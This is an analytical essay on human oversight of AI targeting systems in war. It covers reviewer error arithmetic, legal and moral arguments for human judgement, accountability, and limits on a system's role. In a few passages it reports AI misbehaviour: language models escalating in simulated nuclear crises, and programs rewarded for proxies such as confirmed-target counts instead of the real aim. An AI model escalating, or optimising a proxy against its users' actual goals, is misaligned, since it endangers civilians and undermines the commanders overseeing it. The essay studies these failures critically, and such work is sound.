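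Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong. Let d be the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, and r the share of right ones that they reject. The wrong nominations that survive are e(1 − d) of the total, and the right ones that survive are (1 − e)(1 − r). So:

wrong share after review = e(1 − d) ÷ [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

The table applies this formula to 1,000 nominations of which 100 are wrong, about the error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender.

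| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (d) | Right ones rejected (r) | Total rejected | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10% |
| Discerning | 50% | 5% | 95 | 5.5% |
| Rejects at random | 40% | 40% | 400 | 10% |
| Doubts mostly the right ones | 10% | 30% | 280 | 12.5% |

The discerning reviewer approves 50 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so the share of wrong targets falls from 10% to 5.5%. The random reviewer rejects more than four times as many nominations, but the share stays at 10%. The army carries out 60 wrong strikes instead of 100, the same reduction it would get by deleting 40% of the list unread. The reviewer who doubts mostly the right targets raises the share of wrong ones.

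The same rule is easier to see in terms of odds:

odds of being wrong after review = odds before review × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − r)

When d equals r, the last two terms cancel and review does not change the wrong share. Review lowers that share only if people reject wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones.

A low rejection rate proves just as little about how carefully someone reviews nominations. If only one nomination in a hundred is wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of them, which is much like the rejection rate of someone who approves nearly everything without reading it.

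In these terms, automation bias lowers d and algorithm aversion raises r. Kahn and colleagues conclude that correcting one does not automatically correct the other. Suppose an army simply tells its officers to be more sceptical, and the discerning reviewer then rejects 70% of the wrong targets but also 40% of the right ones. By the formula, the share of approved targets that are wrong falls only from 5.5% to 5.3%. The army avoids 20 more wrong strikes but loses 315 more sound targets, which may be acceptable when bombing buildings but probably not when intercepting missiles.

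Calculating d and r requires knowing which nominations were wrong. Experimenters know this because they set the correct answers. After a real strike, an army may discover what it hit, but it will seldom learn whether a nomination it rejected was correct.

The figures can also change as software improves. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People presumably stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose better software halves the error rate to 5%. If the discerning reviewer stays as alert as before, the share of approved targets that are wrong falls to 2.7%. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of wrong targets while rejecting 1% of right ones, that share falls only to 4.1%.

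That is still better than 5.5%, so a more accurate machine can reduce errors even if the human reviewer pays less attention. But if the new software also triples the number of nominations to 3,000, the relaxed reviewer approves 120 wrong targets, compared with the 50 that the alert reviewer approved before.

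## Why the judgement should be human, and the case against

A more accurate machine can reduce wrong strikes even if the person who checks its work pays less attention. As software improves, an army might therefore ask why it still needs that person. Defenders of human judgement reply that the law places the decision on people, that whoever decides to kill should weigh the decision and be able to answer for it, and that people notice what software misses. These arguments are separate, and better software would weaken some more than others. Many writers on both sides have autonomous weapons in mind, but most of their reasons also apply to an officer who approves a program's proposals.

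### The legal argument

International humanitarian law places duties on people, not on software. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), those who plan, order or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement.

Commanders don't have to judge an attack unaided. They have always relied on maps and subordinates, and more recently on computer estimates of civilian casualties. The ICRC accepts such tools and thinks some could protect civilians, for instance by tracking where civilians are or by recognising the emblem on a hospital. It objects when someone launches an attack solely on a system's output, without considering the other information reasonably available, and calls that person a "human rubber stamp".

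Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, denies that the law of armed conflict requires human judgement. His position is most plausible for the duty to verify a target. Whether a warehouse holds rockets is a question of fact, and a commander who uses a well-tested instrument to answer it may be doing everything feasible.

It is much less plausible for proportionality, which has no formula. Dorsey warns that armed forces increasingly turn this judgement into arithmetic. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more senior commander's approval. The cut-off only determines who decides, but an officer with a cut-off of ten may come to treat nine deaths as acceptable, however little military value the target has.

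Lawyers test such judgements by asking what a "reasonable commander", competent and acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Two commanders could disagree about the warehouse and both meet this standard. The standard also covers what a commander should have known. If a recent photograph of bakery vans was one click away, an officer can hardly defend the strike by saying that nobody opened it.

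The standard could weaken as practice changes. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) worry in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that fast, software-led targeting will become the norm by which people judge what is reasonable. If every headquarters gives its reviewers two minutes, two minutes may start to look like enough. They insist that a high tempo releases nobody from the law, and a court could still find a common practice unreasonable. But courts have had little chance to do so. When Bo (2025) reviewed the question in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

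The law also requires more than the power to stop a strike. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar distinguishes human control, which includes the ability to intervene in time, from human judgement, which means assessing whether an attack is lawful in its circumstances. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so. An officer who can stop an attack on such a person has control over it, but must find out what the person is doing now to judge whether the attack is lawful.

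Villar thinks officers can still judge when a system only displays information, but not when it generates target profiles, because a profile removes the context. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a weaker claim in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Based on the reported Israeli use of such systems, they say the systems could constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. The weaker claim seems right, since an officer who has enough time and the evidence behind the profile can still judge.

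### The moral argument

Some critics would object to machines killing people even if machines made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. He thought a human should decide afresh each time. Heller (2023) quotes and rejects this passage in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions but carries out rules that people wrote, so whenever it kills, those people have decided to kill.

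Heller is right that the program has no will of its own, but deciding to attack rocket lorries in general is different from deciding to attack a particular lorry that has stopped outside a school. The person who wrote the program's rule never considered the school, and Heyns wants somebody to consider it.

Taken strictly, though, Heyns's demand would rule out much ordinary warfare. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference does not consider each person standing there. Heller complains that critics have an outdated picture of killing in war as mostly face to face. A more defensible version would require a fresh decision about each attack, not each victim. This also fits the law better, because the legal duties concern attacks.

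On this version of the argument, nominal approval is hardly better than full autonomy. An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is male has not weighed the attack, even if they sign off on it.

The moral argument also concerns answering for an attack afterwards, which means giving reasons for it and accepting blame if they were bad. An officer who compared the warehouse with other targets and chose to strike at night can explain that choice to an inquiry or a bereaved family, while one who only pressed a button can say little more than that the system proposed the building. The army can still apologise and pay compensation, and some families may care more about that than about one officer's reasons, but it can't explain the attack unless somebody in it knew why it was worth making.

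### What people notice

Of the arguments for human judgement, the practical one is the most vulnerable to better software. Accuracy measured in one place may not hold in another, and Bo points out that many states acknowledge how hard it is to train a system to recognise people who have stopped fighting, are wounded or are surrendering.

People can sometimes fill these gaps. The analyst who recognised a disguised person by an uneven walk had gone back to the footage, and the one who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 had looked beyond the official label. An officer who has only the target file can do neither, so the practical argument gives that officer's approval little support.

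In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro doubts that people have much of an advantage over AI even in the field. In his "white van problem", intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. The van alone proves very little, so they go by how it moves, the time of day and what is normal in the area. Defenders of human judgement say that nobody can write such cues into a program. Santoro replies that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model could in principle use them too. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He also disputes the objection that battles are too varied for any training data, because a situation that is too hard for a model trained on many past operations will probably be too hard for one tired person as well.

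This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the person and the model have the same information. Santoro more or less grants this, because he distrusts an override by an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier at a roadblock may know that white vans are bringing food to a wedding in the village. A model could use that fact, but nobody has entered it. The soldier can also learn something new by telephoning the village or walking up to a van.

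Software is starting to do some of this searching. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines language-model agents that plan their own steps and operate other tools. A commander could tell such an agent that one of several trucks carries a hostage. The agent would search the available sensor data and might connect a patch of blue in footage from three cameras with the hostage's clothing. If a drone and a patrol reported different sizes for a convoy, the agent could treat the discrepancy as a clue instead of averaging the two figures.

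Davidovic argues that the abilities that make these agents useful also take initiative and interpretation away from people, leaving whoever approves the result with little to judge. She thinks armed forces cannot justify using them to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. Her conclusion assumes that human judgement is necessary. Someone who values that judgement only because it catches errors would first want to know how often the agents are wrong.

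### Who answers for a nominal approval

Suppose the army strikes the warehouse and finds that it held food. An analyst chose the label ten years ago, the database managers never reviewed it, the designers left the label's date off the screen, and a commander allowed two minutes per file. An officer then approved the strike. The officer is the easiest to blame, because the approval is a single act recorded with a name and a time.

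In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure that they had limited control over. She named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much water remained, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures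 the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make a serious mistake, but they made it because their instruments misled them, much as an old label can mislead an officer.

Blame can also be divided among so many people that nobody is held responsible. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame pressure from the commander while the commander blames the intelligence. War crimes of this kind generally require intent, so an honest mistake is not a crime. Heller therefore thinks machines would create no new problem, since a soldier who mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank already escapes punishment. Bo answers that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable. She expects criminal law to focus more on failures of supervision and foreseeable risks.

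The Minab strike illustrates why it matters whose failures the law examines. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a documentary that records of Iranian sites went years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. The analyst also said the agency's leaders knew this and considered the upkeep acceptable. If this one person's allegation is true, the people who knew most about the danger may never have signed for a strike, and punishing whoever did sign would not fix the records.

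Santoro would extend responsibility to everyone in the chain, using the distinctions military law already draws between mistake, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored known faults would bear more responsibility than one who followed the protocols in good faith. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) likewise stresses that a chain of human decisions always precedes a weapon's deployment, so responsibility is always present. Even if so, a court would still need to know who chose the wrong label and who had the power to correct it, and an approval record containing only the last officer's name would do little to show this.

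The officer's signature can also make an attack look more careful than it was. Villar argues that the public sees a military operation as legitimate partly because it believes soldiers take due care to spare civilians, and that human approval suggests such care. If the approval is a "nominal input", with no legal or moral reflection behind it, that impression is false. She also thinks that the turn to decision-support systems is an attempt to win public acceptance. She offers little evidence about motives, and the wish for speed would be enough to explain the systems' adoption. Still, an official who answers a question about care by pointing to human approval can mislead the public without intending to.

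### The case for deciding in advance

Critics of last-minute approval do not want to remove people altogether. They want people to make the important decisions earlier.

Heller bases his case on how people behave in combat. He cites a 1993 experiment in which trained naval officers assessed the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions and failed to allow for how reliable its sources were. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. According to Heller, warning people about their biases does little, and telling them they will have to account for their decisions helps only somewhat. He prefers what he calls "meaningful human certification", in which people program and activate a weapon in the calmer moments before combat.

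Cummings, who flew fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor of robotics, proposed certification in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). One of her examples is from 1994, when American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller had given the helicopters permission to enter the area but had not told the colleague who was talking to the fighters. One investigation of the shootdown counted 130 human errors.

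Cummings wants certification at two levels. A senior commander would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that passed this test. The test is still useful, though her 2019 assessment of the technology is dated. She judged then that systems relying on machine-learning vision could not pass for moving or unexpected targets, so people still had to control those attacks.

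Santoro adds that somebody has to choose how to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks. Suppose 200 white vans approach a checkpoint. Ten carry bombs, and the other 190 carry three civilians each. The army can run its program at a cautious or an aggressive setting.

| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb vans hit | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ordinary vans hit | 2 of 190 | 19 of 190 |
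| Civilian deaths if each missed bomb kills 10 | 46 | 67 |
| Civilian deaths if each missed bomb kills 20 | 86 | 77 |

Neither setting avoids both kinds of error. Santoro argues that individual soldiers will be inconsistent if they choose the balance between them under pressure. He would have the armed forces fix the balance beforehand, in line with doctrine and the law, and build it into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, such as an unexpected change in the pattern of attacks, rather than second-guess each attack.

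The cautious setting leads to fewer deaths on a quiet road, and the aggressive one leads to fewer beside a crowded market, so whoever chooses the setting needs to know where the vans are going. The aggressive setting would also be very hard to defend in law, even where it minimises civilian deaths, because 19 of the 28 vans it hits are ordinary and the law requires soldiers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt.

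### Mistakes made without time pressure

Deciding early gives people more time, but they can still get the facts wrong. Cummings describes the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps led them to aim at the embassy, and the review failed to catch the error. Cummings concedes that such mistakes happen when people choose targets, though she thinks it is at least clear who is accountable. At Minab, too, the wrong label went uncorrected for years, even though nobody was in a hurry.

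People do not always write rules calmly either. Within hours of the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel issued an order that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. A system with that number built in would have applied it with perfect consistency. Santoro is right that consistency matters, but applying a bad rule consistently makes its effects worse.

Heller's evidence is also weaker for deliberate strikes. He accepts that a different choice architecture can reduce the effect of emotion, but he says that armies do not choose the circumstances in which their soldiers fight. That is true of a crew under missile attack, but a headquarters that plans to bomb a warehouse in three days chooses the screen, the deadline and the number of files per officer. Officers there can decide in one of Heller's cooler moments, and the army can also test its software thoroughly.

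### If machines make fewer mistakes

The most uncomfortable objection to human choice is that it could lead to more deaths. Shany (2025) notes in *Programmed to Obey* that supporters of autonomous weapons argue these could harm civilians less than weapons that people operate. Suppose people choosing targets hit the wrong place in 5% of 10,000 attacks, and a machine does so in 3%. Insisting on human choice would then mean 500 wrong strikes instead of 300, and the people living in those 200 extra places would have good reason to prefer the machine.

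Bo doubts that anyone can make this comparison properly. There are no good statistics on how often people choose wrong targets, and states have not agreed what error rate is tolerable. The objection is fair, but without such figures nobody can show that people do better, either. Cummings's test is also hard to apply, because it requires a weapon to outperform people, and nobody has measured how well people perform.

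Like Woodcock and Dorsey, Bo thinks the comparison leaves out the arrangement armies mostly use, in which people and software work together. If reviewers with their own sources caught half of the machine's 300 errors and rejected few sound targets, the combination would make 150 errors and do better than either alone. If the reviewers approved everything, it would still make 300. Armed forces could find out which case is closer to the truth by running exercises with known answers.

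A lower error rate may not mean fewer errors if faster software leads to many more attacks. Heller finds a related objection to autonomous weapons the most persuasive: by reducing casualties, they could make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds, however, that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

Better data could settle much of this, but not what counts as excessive harm. Tests can measure how well a program predicts civilian deaths, but not whether it correctly judges how many are too many, because commanders themselves don't agree on the answer. Developers could train a program to match experienced commanders' judgements. It would then reproduce whatever tolerance for civilian deaths those commanders had acquired, and people would still have to decide whether they wanted that tolerance in the next war.

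Data wouldn't settle whether Heyns was right either. If the machine made the fewest mistakes working alone, anyone who valued human judgement only for preventing errors should give it up. That result wouldn't refute Heyns's argument, but its defenders would have to explain themselves to the people in those 200 extra places. They might say that an attack wrongs even the people it may lawfully kill if nobody has weighed it. Even if that answer is right, it can't justify keeping an officer who approves strikes without reading the file, because nobody has weighed those attacks either.

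## Defined objectives and limits on the system's role

If nobody weighs an attack at the moment of approval, people can do part of the weighing earlier, when they decide what the software is for. A defined objective is an explicit statement of what a system is to achieve or estimate that people set before using the system. A role limit confines a system to named tasks and contexts and reserves other tasks for people. For example, an army might use a program to estimate whether a building holds rockets but prohibit using it to nominate the building for attack.

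Both practices apply to the earlier steps, where filtering and ranking can determine most of a decision before the approving officer sees a proposal. They do not give the officer more time or better information.

### An objective that people can check

Suppose a headquarters asks its software for "the best targets" near the border. "Best" could mean the most valuable, the easiest to confirm or the quickest to reach. If the commander doesn't specify which, the software will use the meaning a developer chose, probably months earlier and far from the war.

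A better request would be to estimate how likely each warehouse within 30 kilometres of the city is to hold rockets today, using only data from the past 48 hours. An officer who knows nothing about how the program works can then reject an estimate that relies on a ten-year-old label. Staff can also check the estimates against whatever the army later learns about the buildings, which they could not do with a request for the "best" targets.

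Some systems search for a plan instead of estimating a fact. The commander's aim in the warehouse case is to cut rocket fire on the city, so the objective could read:

maximise the expected fall in rocket fire, using only targets that people have validated and weapons that are in stock

The commander sets the aim and the conditions, and the software searches among the plans that meet them. If it produces a plan to bomb forty empty sheds, the commander can ask how much each shed contributes to the aim.

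A program may not pursue the objective its developers wrote down. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system that developers reward for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine". It might perform well in training but badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics, because such tactics are hard to anticipate in training data. A clear objective can also be a bad one. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, Zhou and Greipl warn that software cannot improve a targeting policy that breaks the law, and may spread the harm faster and more widely.

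### Whether to use the system at all

The ICRC's 2025 submission makes preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems. Before working out how to use such a system, an army should ask whether to use it at all. It should check that the system suits the particular task and context, and that it has clear goals and good data. It should then use the system only in tasks and contexts for which the system has passed rigorous testing and review.

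The program that flags rocket stores, for example, was right 90% of the time in its old region and 50% in the new one. Its goal is clear, but its data and tests come from the old region. Under the ICRC's conditions, the army should not use it to label buildings in the new region until somebody tests it there. The army could still use software to sort photographs by date, which works much the same everywhere.

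A strict reading of these conditions would rule out a lot of software at the start of a war, when nobody has local test data. The ICRC observes that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting begins, because each side tries to act in ways the other doesn't expect. A program that met the conditions in the first week could fail them by the fourth. An army could start with a few narrow tasks and add others as staff check the results, but it would be slower in the days when it most wants speed. The delay seems acceptable for deliberate strikes, but is harder to accept when rockets are already landing.

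One of the two uses the ICRC would exclude altogether is nuclear command and control. Its own conditions are almost impossible to meet there, because nobody has data from a nuclear exchange on which to test a program. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that advanced language models have shown a strong tendency to escalate in simulated nuclear crises when time was short. Newer models may behave differently, but testing them in a real crisis would mean taking the risk that the exclusion is supposed to prevent.

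The ICRC also says that decision-support systems must never produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into autonomous weapons that attack people. If a system produced the profile "adults carrying long tubes near lorries" and armed drones attacked anyone who fitted it, nobody would judge whether a particular man was carrying a rocket or a drainpipe. The decision-support system would not use force itself, but its profile would determine whom the drones attacked.

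The word "directly" could leave a loophole in this rule. An army might have an officer take 20 seconds to approve each profile before it goes to the drones, then argue that the feed is no longer direct. The ICRC would surely object, because it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But an army that rejects such a ban could claim that this nominal approval satisfies the recommendation.

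### How wide a task can be

The ICRC's conditions assume that an army knows what the system's task is, which is hard to establish for some products. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank CSET, lists four warning signs for commanders to look for in a system's scope, the range of uses for which it is suitable. The system may face conditions unlike those in its training data, it may make predictions about people, its uses may be poorly defined, or its output may be presented as certain when it concerns something nobody can know.

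One example of changed conditions is using a program that finds flooded buildings in aerial photographs in a new region. A program trained on pictures of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. Users can't always easily see that a program is performing worse.

Poorly defined uses are more of a problem with language models. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the framework, contrasts a narrow tool with all-purpose chatbots. The narrow tool works out from an image which areas an observer at a given point, such as a sniper, can see, and a soldier can often check the answer on the spot. Companies have demonstrated chatbots as a "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to drones. Users are likely to use such a product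 for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

A chatbot's manner makes it easy to use for tasks it wasn't tested on. Suppose its developers have tested it only on summarising reports. If an officer asks whether to bomb a warehouse, it may well answer in the same fluent style, and nothing on the screen will show that it hasn't been tested on such questions.

Limits on a system's role may also need to specify who can use it. Probasco and colleagues consider a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer, who can check the summaries. They would not give the same tool to a senior commander, who may lack the background to notice missing or invented details.

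One proposal is to set clear guidelines for chatbots and also build guardrails into the software. The guardrails matter more, because a guideline works only if tired officers remember it. An army that wants a chatbot only to summarise reports can deny it access to both the target list and the channel for fire orders, so that it cannot nominate a warehouse as a target even if someone asks it to.

Limits can also depend on the situation. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context. They cite the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a short-range gun that defends ships and can fire by itself. Crews may switch on automatic firing only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. The accidental Patriot launch against an American F/A-18 in 2003 shows why crews need such a procedure.

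### Describing, predicting and recommending

Targeting software can describe, predict or recommend. It describes when it reports six lorries outside a warehouse at noon, predicts when it gives a 70% chance that launchers will arrive tonight, and recommends when it proposes a strike at nine o'clock with a particular bomb. Zhou and Greipl urge particular caution with predictions and recommendations because, depending on the data behind them, it may be doubtful whether a military can lawfully rely on them when deciding to use force.

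One example is a system that predicts the risk an individual poses. Civilians lose their legal protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a prediction that a man is likely to fight next week does not determine whether attacking him now is lawful. If developers trained the system on past arrests in one district, its predictions may mostly reflect whom the police used to arrest there.

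Predictions about people are also hard to test. An analyst can compare "six lorries" with the photograph immediately, but has to wait until morning to check whether the launchers came. If the army bombs the warehouse before then, nobody will find out whether they would have come. Officers can therefore check fewer of these predictions the more often they act on them.

Better software won't remove all of this uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare the enemy's next move to a coin toss. After enough tosses, someone can be almost certain that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but still can't predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues worry much less about predictions based on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land.

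A recommendation adds a judgement about what matters. To propose a strike at nine o'clock, a program has to weigh the chance of catching the launchers against the danger to anyone still in the building. Whoever chose what the program should maximise also decided how much weight each would get, perhaps without realising it.

Descriptions can also be wrong. The label on the school in Minab, for example, was out of date. An analyst or a program has to infer even a description as plain as "rocket store" from lorries, crates and intercepted calls. Armies still need predictions, because the rule of proportionality concerns the harm they expect. Zhou and Greipl see a use for software that recommends weapons and methods of attack that endanger fewer civilians. Their advice is best read as calling for stronger evidence when a system predicts or recommends, and for a ban only where that evidence cannot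 be obtained.

### Dividing up the work on the warehouse

The table shows one way to allocate the tasks in the warehouse case. "System may do" means that software completes the task and people check samples of the results. "System may advise" means that a person has to assess each output before anyone relies on it. "People only" means that people may use data from the system, but the system must not offer an answer to the question itself.

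| Task | Allocation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim and the standard of identification | People only | Every later output depends on these choices |
| Sort images and reports, and show the date of each | System may do | Anyone can compare the result with the originals |
| Block a nomination if the building is on the no-strike list | System may do | A wrong block costs a delay, and people can lift it |
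| Judge what the building contains | System may advise | The label is an inference and may be out of date |
| Predict when the building will be empty | System may advise | People change their habits, especially in a war |
| Map the homes and clinics that share its power line | System may advise | Software can trace links that planners overlook, but the records may have gaps |
| Match a weapon to the building | System may advise | The goal is clear once people have stated the effect they want |
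| Estimate how many civilians a strike would harm | System may advise | The estimate depends on doubtful data about who is inside |
| Decide whether the building is a military objective | People only | This is a legal judgement about present circumstances |
| Decide whether the expected harm is excessive | People only | There is no agreed quantity for software to calculate |
| Choose to strike, wait or drop the target | People only | This choice weighs all the other answers together |
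| Send the approved order to the aircraft | System may do | Software can copy an order without changing it |
| Pause the attack if new images show people arriving | System may do | A false alarm usually costs only a delay |

In this table, software has more freedom when a mistake would delay an attack than when it would cause one. A program may block a nomination by itself, but it must never treat a building's absence from the no-strike list as clearance to attack. The school in Minab was on a target list when it should have been on a list of protected places. The automatic pause is more debatable, because a false alarm could lead to deaths in the city if the enemy is loading rockets at that moment. A commander might reasonably restrict automatic pauses to deliberate strikes.

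Zhou and Greipl want armies to invest in software made specifically to protect civilians. Engineers could use it to see how buildings are connected, so that a strike on a warehouse does not also cut the electricity to a clinic.

Other ways of dividing the work between people and software are defensible. A cautious army might not let software label buildings at all, and one with good local tests might let it remove obvious bakeries from the list on its own. The division in the table preserves the option of striking at night only if the person who makes the final choice can also order that strike.

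### Weapon matching and excessive harm

Zhou and Greipl argue that AI performs well when people can turn a clear goal into a mathematical problem, and they include choosing a type of weapon among their examples. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that current tools can match weapons to targets reliably. These views are compatible, because a clear goal is necessary but not sufficient for AI to perform well. For a warehouse, "Destroy the contents and leave the walls standing" is a clear goal, but the right bomb depends on how thick the walls are and what is inside. If the warehouse is full of rockets, they may explode too, and a program that lacks this fact can choose the wrong bomb even if its calculations are correct.

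Proportionality does not even have a clear goal. Two strikes might each be expected to kill five civilians, one on a shed with two old rockets and the other on a warehouse with 200 rockets ready for launch. A program with a fixed limit on civilian deaths would either allow both or block both. But the strike on the shed would almost certainly be unlawful, while the strike on the warehouse might well be lawful.

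Developers could give the program a ratio instead, say one civilian death for every 40 rockets destroyed. The program would then distinguish the two cases. But whoever chose 40 would be deciding in advance what counts as excessive harm, for buildings they had never seen. The value of destroying 200 rockets also depends on whether the city has shelters and how soon the enemy can restock. Developers could add these factors, but somebody would have to choose a weight for each.

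An army can test whether officers have started to rely on a harm estimate in place of their own judgement. It could give them pairs of practice cases with the same expected harm but very different military value. Officers who approve both cases, or reject both, across many pairs are probably following the harm estimate alone.

### When the measure replaces the aim

Reducing rocket fire is hard to use as an objective because a strike's effect may take weeks to appear and changes in rocket fire may have many causes. A headquarters may therefore use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and usually moves with the real aim, and the number of confirmed targets is a tempting choice.

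Suppose the software can fill ten places on tomorrow's target list with sheds or with suspected rocket stores. Staff can confirm 95% of the sheds before the strike but only 60% of the stores, and they drop any target they can't confirm. Destroying a shed prevents one rocket launch every ten days, while destroying a store prevents three a day.

| List | Confirmed targets expected | Launches prevented per day |
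|---|---|---|
| Ten sheds | 9.5 | about 1 |
| Ten suspected stores | 6 | 18 |

A program that maximises confirmed targets picks the sheds. It meets its objective, and the headquarters can report more targets and fewer failures, but the city gets almost no relief. Civilians near the sheds would also bear a risk for hardly any military gain. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers could accidentally reward a program for choosing targets this way, but a headquarters could also do so deliberately because confirmed targets look good in a report. The target counts that the Pentagon gave Congress show which numbers officials find easy to present, but they don't show that anyone built Maven to use confirmed targets as a proxy for success.

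To detect the problem, staff have to keep measuring progress toward the real aim separately. If the number of targets doubles over a month and rocket fire stays the same, someone should review the list. This check is imperfect, since rocket fire may fall because the enemy has run short of fuel, or hold steady because new supplies have arrived. Staff can learn more by taking twenty recent targets and judging how much each one contributed to the aim, without seeing the program's score.

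Even an objective that states the real aim needs limits. A program whose only objective is to reduce rocket fire might propose bombing the power station that serves half the town, so the objective for the warehouse case allows only targets that people have validated.

### A ranking can decide within a modest role

A system can keep to its formal role and still determine the outcome. Suppose the software may only advise on which buildings deserve attention. It ranks 300 candidates, and the staff have time to examine 30. People formally judge every target, but the ranking determines which 270 buildings nobody examines, and no rule in the allocation table forbids this.

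Staff can check the ranking by examining a random sample from below the cut. If 27 of the 270 there deserved a place among the 30 above it, a sample of 30 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only three did, the chance is about 30%, so a single sample that finds none proves little. Each sample takes as much work as a full day's list, so a headquarters could take one a week and combine the results.

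The order of the 30 files can also affect which ones a team approves. An army could test this in an exercise by giving two teams the same files in different orders. If each team mostly approves whichever files come first, the ranking is more than advice. The army should then either show the files in random order or treat the ranking as a decision and test it to that standard.

### Roles that grow after deployment

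An army may set sensible limits on a system for one unit and one task, then find a few years later that the system does much more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how quickly Maven spread. The XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and the test "did not go especially well". By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. In 2025 a senior official put the number of active users at 20,000, and by early 2026 there were licences in every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world. The Pentagon has also been moving to make Maven a formal programme of record and expand its role, according to a news summary on the page for CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026).

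Expanding a system's role can be reasonable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using similar software to supply artillery units with ammunition, and think it could help with almost any repeated decision that draws on large amounts of mixed data. An error in planning ammunition supply might leave a battery short of shells, which is serious but less dangerous than wrongly listing a school as a target. The danger is greater when a system that described buildings starts nominating them as targets, or when a system tested in one region is used in another where nobody has tested it.

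Such a move may not require anyone's permission. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a good decision-support system lets users redesign their own workflows and quickly connect new sources of data. These features are useful, but they also let users change the system's role. Suppose a planner saves time by setting the screen to copy every building rated above 80% into the draft list of nominations. The program still only estimates what buildings contain, but its estimates are now used to nominate targets. An update can have a similar effect, because a supplier that replaces the language model inside a system may change the outputs while the name and the screen stay the same.

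The ICRC recommends new tests and a new legal review whenever the intended use changes or a modification alters what the system does. It also wants armies to be able to suspend a system until they have fixed a problem. All of this depends on somebody noticing the change. The most direct way to notice it would be to log which tasks people use the system for, and with what data, and regularly compare the log with the list of authorised tasks. Permission to use the system could also expire, say after 90 days, so that a commander has to look at the current use before renewing the permission.

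Probasco and colleagues want commanders to be able to reverse a deployment if conditions change. This becomes harder as the targeting staff shrinks. A headquarters that has used Maven to cut its targeting staff to a hundredth of its former size may have nobody left who remembers how to do the work by hand. A commander in that position has the authority to suspend the system but will be very reluctant to do so. An army can test whether its staff can still work without the system by switching it off for a day during an exercise and counting how many targets they assess properly.

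### Limits that armed forces have published

The United States has published some limits of this kind, including a rule in its 2018 targeting doctrine against basing a strike solely on a mechanical or numerical process. A US-backed declaration on military AI, reproduced on the website of the Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing, calls on states to give such systems "explicit, well-defined uses", but each state has to write those limits itself.

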